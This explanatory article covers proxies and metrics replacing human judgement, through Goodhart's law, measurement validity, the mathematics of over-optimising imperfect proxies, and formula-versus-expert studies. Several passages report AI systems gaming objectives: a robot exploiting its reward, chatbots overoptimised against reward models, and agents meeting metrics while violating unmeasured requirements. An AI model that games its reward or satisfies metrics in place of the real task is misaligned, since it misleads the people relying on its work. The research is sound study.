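# How AI scores and metrics replace human judgement in robots, military targeting and consumer apps

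## What it means for a score to stand in for a judgement

In machine learning, a program fits a rule to examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. The result is usually a number, such as the probability that a user will click on a video, the reward a robot has earned for its last movement, or a rating of how closely a person's phone records resemble those of known fighters. Organisations use these numbers to settle questions that an editor, an engineer or an intelligence officer once settled by judgement. The resulting decisions are sometimes better than the person's and sometimes far worse, and it can be hard to say who is responsible for a bad one.

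A *score* is a number that a model attaches to a person, an object or an action. A *threshold* is the value of a score above which an action follows, such as refusing a loan or suspending an account. The *target quality* is what the score is meant to measure, such as whether a patient needs care or whether a man is a combatant. It is usually hard to measure, so the model's builders use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that takes its place. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) gives the examples of clicks as a proxy for what people like, pupils' test scores for good teaching, and arrests for crime.

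A *label* is the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Many labels are proxies too, which is easy to forget when the data column is named after the quality it stands in for. Thomas and Uminsky retell a case from Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, who looked at which entries in a medical record best predicted a later stroke. Accidental injury, a benign breast lump and colonoscopy were among the strongest predictors, though none makes sense as a cause. The data recorded strokes only through billing codes for people who had gone to a doctor and had the tests, so the model was largely identifying people who use health care a lot.

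A judgement here means a decision by a person who can look into the circumstances of the case, give reasons, and answer for them when someone objects. An analyst can often list the inputs that pushed a score up, but a person still has to decide whether those inputs ought to count. In the interview *The Greatest Number* (Porter and Florin), the historian of science Theodore Porter describes how experts left to themselves make adjustments and exceptions, and how rules block reasonable requests because the people who wrote them could not foresee the situation. He also warns against idealising discretion, because welfare officials who hand out benefits by their own sense of need may favour people close to them, and people seen as different do worst.

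### Label, objective, output

A proxy can displace a judgement at three points in a system, and the failures differ enough that it is worth keeping them apart.

A score can stand in for a judgement as the label a model is trained to predict. A video app wants to recommend what people like, but its engineers have no record of what people like, so they train a model to predict clicks. Clicks are an *engagement metric*, a count of user behaviour that a firm uses to rank content or judge a product. The system then treats the videos a user is most likely to click as the best recommendations.

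A score can be the objective, the quantity that a system tries to make as large as possible. A learning robot has a *reward function*, a rule that scores its actions. TDWI's *Goodhart's Law and AI* (2026) retells a well-known case in which a robot that was supposed to learn to move quickly made itself very tall and fell over, which covered distance faster than walking. The measurement was accurate, but the search went wrong by finding one of the few movements that are fast without being walking.

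A score can also be the output that someone acts on. For example, a program might rate every man in a district by how closely he resembles known fighters, and an officer might approve a strike on anyone above a threshold after a glance at the screen. Such a program is a *decision support system*, software that sorts information and recommends actions to a person who formally decides. The danger specific to this use is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. This bias can do harm even when the label is sound and the system isn't maximising anything.

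Thomas and Uminsky treat all such cases as one problem. They are right that deep learning makes a measure the target by definition, since training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a cost function. But they don't separate the measure a model is trained on from the measure a system is used to raise. A model that predicts clicks is trained to reduce its prediction error, which does not by itself increase anybody's clicks. The pressure on clicks begins when a ranking system chooses videos in order to increase them. Their YouTube example shows this kind of pressure on viewing time. Google took hours watched as a sign that viewers were happier, and Guillaume Chaslot, a former engineer at the company, says this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who believe that other media lie keep watching. His claim is an insider's account, not a measurement. Their example of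 schools dismissing teachers over an algorithm's rating is a case of a model's output replacing judgement.

The distinction also matters for their remedies, which are to use several metrics at once, combine them with qualitative accounts, and involve the people the system affects. Several metrics are harder to game than one, but they would not have helped with the strokes if they had all come from the same billing records.

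### Two couriers

In an invented example, the company behind a delivery app wants reliable couriers and judges reliability by acceptance rate, the share of offered orders that a courier takes. Couriers above 85% are offered new orders first. Two couriers, Nadia and Tom, each receive 100 offers in a month.

| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 92 | 80 |
| Refused because the restaurant had closed | 0 | 12 |
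| Refused because of a flood warning on the route | 0 | 6 |
| Refused because the pay was low | 8 | 2 |
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 80% |
| Rate without the excused refusals | 92 of 100, or 92% | 80 of 82, or 97.6% |

By the app's score, Nadia is more reliable than Tom, who falls below the threshold. A dispatcher who reads the reasons for Tom's refusals and excuses 18 of them ranks him above her. Another dispatcher might excuse the refusals for closed restaurants but expect couriers to ride through bad weather. That gives Tom 80 of 88, or 90.9%, and Nadia stays ahead. The ranking depends on whether a flood warning is a good reason to refuse an order, which arithmetic cannot settle.

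If the firm trains a hiring model on these records, with "above 85%" as the label for a reliable courier, Tom will count as unreliable. If he works nights, when restaurants close, the model may learn that night workers are unreliable, and it will still predict the label quite accurately.

If acceptance rate is the objective, software that allocates orders can raise the fleet's average by never offering the orders that couriers tend to refuse, which leaves customers in hard-to-serve districts waiting. Couriers can also raise the average by accepting every order and then cancelling the ones they don't want, as long as cancellations don't count.

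The firm might do neither of these things and act on the output by giving Tom fewer orders. A supervisor who sees only "80%" on the screen has little to go on except the threshold. If the supervisor also had the list of refusals, ten minutes to read it and the authority to overrule the threshold, they could fix the problem without any change to the model.

### Goodhart and Campbell

The worry that a measure may fail under pressure is older than machine learning. In 1971 the British monetary authorities changed how they managed money and credit. The economist Charles Goodhart reviewed what followed in a conference paper, *Problems of monetary management* (1975), and the reprint calls the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy" (Goodhart, 1984). The paper also contains the remark that became *Goodhart's law*, that a steady pattern in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure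 is placed upon it for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) still uses that wording and applies it to credit scores and similar predictions whose subjects can alter their own data at a cost.

*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person text on a central-banking blog that appears to reprint Goodhart's own encyclopedia entry, describes the law's origin. Central banks wanted to control inflation, and each tended to target the monetary aggregate (a total such as cash plus bank deposits) that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the aggregates that the banks had targeted. The text calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Some of the effect may also have been chance, since anyone who picks the tightest of several past relationships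 should expect it to loosen somewhat afterwards.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is broader than the original and vaguer about the cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that her version covers.

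The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the impact of planned social change* (1979), he argued that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". Campbell's claim that the work itself gets worse goes beyond Goodhart, whose concern was a relationship that stopped holding.

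Campbell's examples range from classrooms to the wartime body count. In Texarkana, schools paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to items on that test. Some police departments faced pressure over their clearance rates, the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could then get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which, in one sociologist's interpretation, he had not committed. These confessions improved the clearance rate but undermined justice. Campbell took this evidence seriously but admitted that it was mostly anecdotal, so his law is better read as a warning about where to look for corruption than as an estimate of how often it happens.

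### Whether the number measured the right thing to begin with

Goodhart and Campbell describe how pressure distorts a measure. A measure can also be wrong from the start, without that pressure, and social scientists have tests for this. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) brought those tests to machine learning. It calls the quality to be measured a *construct* and the method chosen to measure it an *operationalisation*. It argues that many of the harms people attribute to unfair algorithms come from a mismatch between the two, which builders overlook because they treat the measurement as if it were the construct.

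One test is reliability, which means checking whether two measurements of the same thing agree. Jacobs and Wallach cite a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience whom a statistical model of teacher effectiveness scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much.

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct and is useful for its purpose. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The couriers' acceptance rate would pass the crudest, face validity, because reliable people plausibly accept more work. It would do badly on content validity, because reliability also includes arriving on time and not dropping orders. Discriminant validity concerns whether a measure picks up something other than the construct, and this one picks up restaurant opening hours. Predictive validity would require the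 rate to forecast something else, such as customer complaints. The remaining aspects are agreement with established measures, support for well-founded hypotheses about the construct, and the consequences of using the number.

Agreement between measures can mislead when they share a fault. COMPAS, a program that rates the risk that a defendant in a US court will reoffend, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. Its scores would probably correlate with those of other programs that also rely on arrests, and the correlation would make it harder to notice that they all use arrests in place of crimes.

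Machine-learning practitioners tend to miss such faults because they usually test a model by checking its predictions on data held back from training. Those data carry the same label as the training data, so a model that has learned the wrong thing can still score well. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, makes a related point using the psychologist Samuel Messick's six aspects of validity. It says that practitioners are most familiar with external validity, the prediction of outside criteria, and would benefit from considering the more qualitative aspects too.

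Most of the tests need an independent assessment of the target quality, such as a health examination to compare with a cost record. Validity is much harder to establish when nobody can go back and check, as with many people whom an army has rated and then killed.

### Why institutions want numbers anyway

Scores replace judgement in large part because they are faster and cheaper to produce. If a dispatcher needs ten minutes to read one courier's refusals, reviewing a fleet of 6,000 takes 1,000 hours, while a computer can calculate all the acceptance rates in less than a second. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a general theory on this asymmetry in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that firms can industrialise any task that reduces to a metric, but checking the results still takes scarce human time, so AI agents may satisfy the metrics while violating requirements that nobody measured.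 Their model describes where incentives lead but doesn't measure how far firms have gone.

Consistency is a more defensible reason to use a score. A fixed rule treats two people with the same record alike. Porter has doubts about rigid rules, but he grants in the interview that the ideal "enforces a kind of equality".

Porter is best known for arguing, in his history *Trust in Numbers* (1995), that officials took up calculation to defend themselves against blame because outsiders distrusted them, not because they admired physics. He goes through the cases in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (Porter, 1996). In the 1920s and 1930s, leading American accountants argued that figures alone mislead and that the public should rely on professional interpretation. They largely lost to regulators who feared for investors' confidence.

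The US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways, is the fullest example. From 1936 the law required it to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could go ahead. Railways and electricity companies attacked its figures in congressional hearings. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used different methods, reached contradictory results and fought openly for more than a decade. Uniform rules of calculation looked like the only way to prevent another such fight. Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance", a form of knowledge that works among people who do not know or trust one another.

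If Porter is right, an exposed official has a reason to prefer the number even when the official's own judgement is better, because a rule is easier to defend than a decision. It is less clear how well this applies to current software. Porter's cases are public bodies and professions under hostile scrutiny, whereas a delivery platform may use acceptance rates mainly because they are cheap. The Corps also published its standard, so its opponents could hold it to that standard. A score whose workings stay secret protects the institution in the same way but leaves its critics without a published standard to hold it to.

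### What different kinds of evidence can show

A mathematical result shows what follows from its assumptions, but not whether a given app or army meets them. Studies that compare formulas with human judges measure accuracy against recorded outcomes, so the comparison can mislead if those outcomes were recorded wrongly or are a poor measure of what was being judged.

The gap between reward and task is unusually easy to see in robot experiments, because the researcher specified the reward and can watch the behaviour. Experiments on people can isolate how a machine's recommendation affects their choices. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on such recommendations, finds that studies mostly use one-off classification tasks with a fixed right answer, and pay more attention to people who follow bad advice than to people who ignore good advice.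 These tasks differ from the work of an analyst who has used the same system for months, on cases where the right answer may never be known.

Field experiments change a ranking for randomly chosen users of a real app, which gives good evidence of cause, but only for outcomes that somebody logs or asks about. Audits examine a system's inputs and outputs from outside, and can show that it treats groups differently without showing why. Leaked documents and testimony are often the only evidence on military systems, and their value depends on what the source could have known and whether anyone independent confirms it. Official investigators may be able to compel records and reconstruct a death minute by minute, but they start work after disasters, so their findings are little help in estimating how often a system works as intended. Legal sources show who must answer for a decision, but that doesn't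 establish whether the score behind it was right.

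## Mathematical results on optimising an imperfect measure

Strathern's popular wording of Goodhart's law leaves open why a measure fails once it becomes a target. Manheim and Garrabrant approach this as a problem of selection. Someone wants more of a target quality but can observe only a proxy, and so keeps whatever scores above a threshold. This can go wrong in four ways:

- *Regressional*: the proxy is the target quality plus noise, so choosing high scores also means choosing lucky noise.
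- *Extremal*: selection reaches a range where the usual relationship breaks down, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows.
- *Causal*: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not raise the quality, as when a teacher alters pupils' marks.
- *Adversarial*: people with other aims exploit the proxy, as in the story of Indians who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones.

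The variants often occur together. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which studies language models trained against a learned reward, gives a hypothetical example of the causal variant. Informative answers tend to be long, so a model that scores answers may learn to reward length. A chatbot trained on those scores would then write longer answers that are no better.

The regressional variant is the only one that nobody can avoid, because no proxy is exact. It is also the easiest to calculate.

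### Selecting on a noisy score

Let V be the target quality, X the error, and U = V + X the proxy. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An employer ranks a very large number of applicants by U and keeps the top 1%.

The variances of independent variables add, so U has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.414. In any normal distribution, the top 1% average 2.665 standard deviations above the mean. (This is the height of the standard normal curve at the cut-off, 0.02665, divided by 0.01.) The chosen applicants therefore have a mean U of 2.665 × 1.414, or about 3.77. V and X contribute equally to this on average, so the mean V is about 1.88. Ranking applicants by V itself would give a mean V of about 2.67.

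If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the variance of U is 1 + 9 = 10, and V accounts for only a tenth of it. The chosen applicants have a mean U of 8.43 but a mean V of only 0.84. In general, the mean V equals the mean V under perfect selection multiplied by the correlation between U and V. That correlation is 0.71 with the smaller error and 0.32 with the larger one.

| Share kept | Mean V, ranking by V itself | Mean V, error of s.d. 1 | Mean V, error of s.d. 3 |
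|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 0.55 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 0.84 |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 2.80 | 1.25 |

The scores overstate the quality of the people chosen, and more so as selection tightens, but quality keeps rising down every column. Strathern's sentence is still true in the sense that the score becomes a poor guide to who is best among those chosen. With an error of standard deviation 1, the correlation between U and V falls from 0.71 among all applicants to about 0.30 within the top 1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination of weakening correlation and improving quality "benign".

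*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems about artificial agents, suggests that Bayesian reasoning can handle the regressional variant. Someone who knows the size of the error should expect a V of U/2 in the first example, not U. This corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the employer hires the same people. The ranking changes only if some scores are noisier than others. An applicant who scores 4 on a test with an error of standard deviation 3 has an expected V of 0.4, while one who scores 3 on a test with an error of standard deviation 1 has an expected V of 1.5 and is the better choice.

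### Errors with heavy tails

The results in the table depend on the error being normally distributed. Extreme values of a normal variable are so rare that a very high score usually comes from high quality combined with a large positive error. When both variables are standard normal, a score of 6 made up of V = 3 and X = 3 is about 8,000 times as likely as one made up of V = 0 and X = 6.

In an invented example where huge errors are less rare, a video app has a million clips whose quality V follows the standard normal distribution. Each clip's score equals V, except that a logging fault adds between 100 and 10,000 points to one clip in every thousand, regardless of quality. If the app promotes the top 1%, it promotes the 1,000 faulty clips, whose mean quality is 0, and the 9,000 best of the rest, whose mean quality is 2.70. The overall mean is 2.43, not far below the 2.67 of perfect selection.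 If the app promotes the top 0.1%, it promotes only the 1,000 faulty clips, and the mean quality is 0, the same as for clips picked at random.

A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding a value x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are a standard example. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that heavy-tailed error can remove the gain from selection altogether. They assume that quality V and error X are independent, that V has a finite mean, and that the tail of X is heavy (in a slightly stronger sense) and sufficiently heavier than the tail of V. As the threshold on the score U rises, the mean V of the selected items falls back to the mean of the whole population, because an extremely high score is nearly always the result of a very large error and so carries almost no information about quality. They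 also prove that if the tail of the error shrinks faster than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the mean V of the selected items grows without bound as the threshold rises.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study what happens before selection reaches the limit. In one case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. As selection tightens, mean quality first rises, then drops sharply to where it started. An item of low quality needs a bigger error to clear the threshold, and under a power law the expected overshoot grows in proportion to the error needed. With the decay rate used in the paper's plots (a power of 3.5) and a threshold of 3, selected items of quality 0 have an expected score of 5, while those of quality 1 have an expected score of about 4.33. The worst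 of the selected items now tend to score highest, so further selection lowers mean quality.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang turn this into a rough rule. If the proxy and the quality have a correlation of ρ, it may be counterproductive to keep a smaller share than √(1/ρ² − 1). By this rule, a correlation of 0.9, which is high for social science, justifies keeping no fewer than about half of the candidates. Keeping the top 1% safely would take a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is too pessimistic for general use, because it comes from cases where quality has an upper limit and the error doesn't. When they gave quality a power-law tail too, but a thinner one than the error's, the reversal in their plotted example came only at about the top one in four million. When quality had the heavier tail, the proxy became an excellent guide at the extreme.

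Kwa and colleagues were mainly interested in chatbots. Developers often train a chatbot to maximise a reward that another model has learned from people's ratings, with a penalty for drifting from the original chatbot. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and is meant to keep the chatbot in the range where the learned reward is reliable. It can fail when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the chatbot could very rarely give an answer that is vastly overrated. If that answer earns a reward of t and appears with probability c/t, it adds c to the average reward, while the penalty shrinks towards zero as t grows.

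Whether this happens depends on how heavy-tailed the errors in real reward models are. Kwa and colleagues sampled two open reward models and found that the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. This suggests that the errors are also light-tailed, but does not prove it. They could not search all possible texts, and the models were small.

### When the error depends on the quality

Heavy-tailed errors can make selection useless, but selection can lower average quality only if the error is related to quality. When the two are independent, a better item is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear the threshold, so the selected group is on average at least as good as the population it came from.

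Such a relationship can also break the reassuring result for light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error has a mean of zero at every level of V. Items with V between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with variance 4, and all others have no error. Very high scores then come almost entirely from mediocre items with large errors. The paper gives the limiting mean of V as 0. The correct limit seems to be 1, because items with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error to reach a high score, but the conclusion still holds that quality stops improving however high the threshold goes.

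Dependence of this kind may explain why *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that training a chatbot too hard on a small reward model reduced the true quality of its answers. This should not happen if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the answers with the largest errors also tend to have features people dislike.

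Majka and El-Mhamdi dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent. If both are normal and quality has the larger variance, the benign result holds whatever the correlation between them. The variance condition guarantees that the proxy and quality are positively correlated. They then constructed a case with a heavy-tailed error that tends to be largest when quality is lowest. Selecting on the proxy in this case drives quality down to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. Heavier tails are therefore not always worse, and predicting the effect of selection requires knowing both the error's tail and how the error relates to quality.

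El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selecting for high scores on an imperfect measure can make mean quality fall without limit. In their worst case, the error has a mean of zero and the same variance at every level of quality, but a thicker tail where quality is lower. They also simulated a simple recommender whose suggestions gradually shift a user's tastes. The measure used to choose among 100,000 versions of the algorithm underestimated how habit-forming the content was. Although the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction across those versions, the version it ranked highest scored 986 on true satisfaction, while the best available version scored 56,539. The simulation is a toy model with made-up parameters, and proves only that such a failure is possible.

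### Objectives that leave something out

A proxy can also fail without noise, by leaving out something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always benefits from more of any attribute, but limited resources force trade-offs. The robot keeps increasing the value of its objective until it approaches the highest value it can reach.

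Their theorem needs two further assumptions. The first is that sufficiently extreme changes to the world, in any direction, are either impossible or undesirable, which typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. Whichever incomplete objective the robot has, the person ends up below any chosen level of utility if that attribute can fall far enough.

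For example, let x be how entertaining a news feed is and y how accurate it is, where both can be negative. The feed can trade one for the other as long as x + y is at most 4. The reader's utility is −(2^−x + 2^−y), so each unit lost from either attribute lowers utility by more than the previous one. The feed starts out dull and accurate, and its software maximises x alone.

| Entertainment x | Accuracy y | Reader's utility |
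|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0 | −1.06 |
| 6 | −2 | −4.02 |
| 8 | −4 | −16.00 |

The objective improves in every row. The reader gains at first, is back at the starting point by the third row, and then loses more with each step. If accuracy could not fall below 0, the software would have to stop at the third row, leaving the reader no worse off than at the start. The theorem therefore needs the assumption about how far an attribute can fall.

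Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that small steps help if the objective contains the attributes for which an extra unit of resources currently adds most to utility. They assume that the robot wastes nothing and gives up omitted attributes only to gain on the ones in its objective. In the example, entertainment is the more valuable attribute until the second row, where the two become equal. Someone who checked the feed at that point could stop the software or give it a new objective. The theorem is therefore an argument against objectives that are never revised, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make a case for frequent revision.

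A proxy can also fail by including something it should have left out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a slight error in the reward function, such as giving some credit for a step on the way to a goal, can produce a completely wrong policy. In its main example, an agent that reaches the goal earns a large reward M and then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. The agent can instead stay at the intermediate step indefinitely and earn an average of M/20. Staying there gives a higher average reward, so the agent never goes on to the goal.

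### Proxies that cannot be gamed

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what it would take for an incomplete proxy to be safe. A *policy* is a rule for how an agent acts in each situation. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Otherwise, they are *unhackable*.

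Their main theorem covers any set of policies with some room to vary in every direction, including the set of all policies that choose actions with fixed probabilities. On such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The same result holds when the set is limited to policies that score nearly the maximum on the proxy.

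The condition is so strict because expected reward is linear in how often the agent takes each action in each situation. It is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that situation. A policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are the frequencies, and a reward function as a direction in the same space. If two reward functions point in even slightly different directions, some move through this space raises expected reward under one and lowers it under the other. An agent that can vary its behaviour freely can make that move.

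Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 point to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot's choice of rooms is fixed, but hackable if the robot can choose at random. Cleaning only the attic then scores 1 on the proxy and is worth 1 to the owner, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom half the time scores 0.5 and is worth 1.5. With a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

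Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if it differs from the true reward only on excellent behaviour that the agent would never find. It also ignores how likely training is to find a bad policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, which starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some reference policy. Hacking then means that the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, which is whether optimising the proxy will make things worse. The 2025 paper proves, under its own assumptions, that the rewards it repairs are not hackable in this sense.

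### Stopping early

Even if almost every proxy is hackable in principle, it may be safe to optimise one up to a point. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proposes stopping before the true reward starts to fall, using an estimate of the angle between the proxy and the true reward.

Geometry explains why such a rule can work. Suppose the designers don't know the true reward but know that its direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's. Any step less than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction must then also raise the true reward, because it is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. Early in training, the policy can move almost straight along the proxy's direction. Later it reaches the limits of what is possible and has to move along them, which bends its path away from that direction. Once the angle reaches 60 degrees, the next step might raise the proxy but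 lower the true reward, so training should stop.

Early stopping prevented over-optimisation in all the paper's experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average, depending on the environment, because the rule is designed for the worst reward function consistent with the angle. Designers also have to know the angle to use the rule, and a team that can't write down the true reward may have little basis for estimating it.

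### Assumptions in practice and the case for mild optimisation

Of the assumptions, independence probably fails most often. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. The selection calculation also assumes a fixed population of candidates, whereas a recommender changes its users. El-Mhamdi and Hoang argue that testing an algorithm on old data cannot detect these changes.

Other assumptions make the results too pessimistic. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot pursues one objective forever, but real projects run out of money or get new instructions. Unhackability requires the proxy and the true objective to agree about every possible policy, including ones that no training run would produce.

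Mild optimisation of a good proxy usually helps because it avoids the conditions these results require. Designers choose a proxy because it correlates with the target quality in ordinary cases, and mild optimisation stays close to those cases. For example, the logging fault ruined the top 0.1% of clips but barely affected the top 1%, and the reader of the news feed gained from the first two units of entertainment.

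*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several proposals for deliberately limiting optimisation. One is the *quantiliser*, an agent that picks at random from the highest-scoring share of the actions a trusted baseline might take. If the share is 1%, no action can become more than 100 times as likely as it was under the baseline. A disaster that the baseline causes one time in a million would then happen at most one time in 10,000.

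Deciding how much optimisation counts as mild is harder, because the proxy score can keep rising while quality falls. In the video example, narrowing the promoted clips from the top 1% to the top 0.1% raises their mean score from about 507 to about 5,050, but lowers their mean quality from 2.43 to 0. A firm that looked only at scores would think the change a great success, though someone who watched twenty of the promoted clips would probably notice the problem.

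## What a number leaves out, and when it beats a human judge

People who check a model's choices also make mistakes. Psychologists have compared experts with formulas since the 1950s, and for predictions that someone can check later, the formula usually does at least as well as the expert. Those comparisons are much less relevant to questions that no later event can settle, such as whether an attack would harm too many civilians.

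### Simple formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, an expert forms an overall impression from the information about a person, while in statistical prediction a formula combines that information. Meehl reviewed studies that used both methods to predict outcomes such as how professors would rate their graduate students, and the formulas did better. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported that in the 25 years since Meehl's book, nobody had shown that experts predicted better than formulas when both had the same recorded information.

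A later count was less one-sided. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither was far ahead. *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) drew on 136 studies and found the formula almost always equal or better. When the two are equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice if it costs less than an expert's time.

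Dawes asked how good the formula has to be. The usual formula multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, using the weights that best fit past outcomes. He also tried giving every input the same weight. For example, one applicant to graduate school has an admission-test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another has 680 and 3.7. Test points and grade points are not comparable, so the formula first converts each figure to standard deviations from the mean. If the test has a mean of 650 and a standard deviation of 75, and grades have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the first applicant gets 1.33 − 1.00 = 0.33. The second gets 0.40 + 1.00 = 1.40 and ranks higher.

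The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome in four of the comparisons that Dawes summarises. For the random weights, the researchers fixed only whether each input raised or lowered the prediction.

| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
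| First-year grades, judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Even random weights beat the average judge in every row. Fitted weights did best with the 861 patients but did worse than equal weights on the grades, where the researchers had only 90 students and ten inputs. Dawes says fitted weights need about 15 or 20 cases per input to be worth using.

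His explanation is that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. In a 1972 study by Einhorn, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived, but a regression that combined their recorded observations did predict survival. The formula still depended on the doctors, who chose and coded its inputs.

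Sometimes a single number predicts better than most experts. Forty-three bank loan officers judged which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years, and on average they classified 74% correctly. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% correctly, and only nine officers beat it.

Some of these comparisons favour the formula. The correlation of 0.19 for the Oregon admissions committee comes from just 23 students, all of whom the committee had admitted. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done, and a correlation shrinks when only the top of the range is included. The committee may therefore have been better at sorting the whole pool than 0.19 suggests. The studies also give the human judge and the formula the same recorded information, which excludes the advantage of a dispatcher who knows about a flood that isn't in the data.

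### The bail study

Missing outcomes are a much bigger problem in criminal justice. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial in jail, based on a prediction of what they would do if released. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used machine learning to make that prediction. In one simulation, following the model could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing a larger share of defendants, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. All categories of crime fell, including violent crime, and these gains could be achieved while also reducing racial disparities.

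These figures are estimates, because nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose the model would release a man whom the judge jailed. Other men with the same record may have behaved well after release, but the judge may have jailed this one because he made a threat in court that isn't in the file. Assuming he would have behaved like the others would make the model look better than it is.

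Kleinberg's team could compare a model with judges because cases reach judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. In an invented example, two judges each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 20 commit a crime. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 16 do. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, have the model pick out the 10 it rates riskiest, and count how many of the other 80 committed a crime. They can do this because the lenient judge released all 80. If only 12 committed a crime, the model has done better than the strict judge while jailing the same number of people.

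This comparison can only test the effect of jailing more people than the lenient judge did. It provides no evidence about how defendants whom even lenient judges jail would behave if released. Both headline figures involve releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, so both depend on assumptions about how they would have behaved.

A judge might also have aims that the model leaves out, such as preventing violence in particular or avoiding racial inequity. Sensible choices made for those aims could then look like bad predictions. The falls in every category of crime and the results on racial disparities make it less likely that such aims explain the whole gap.

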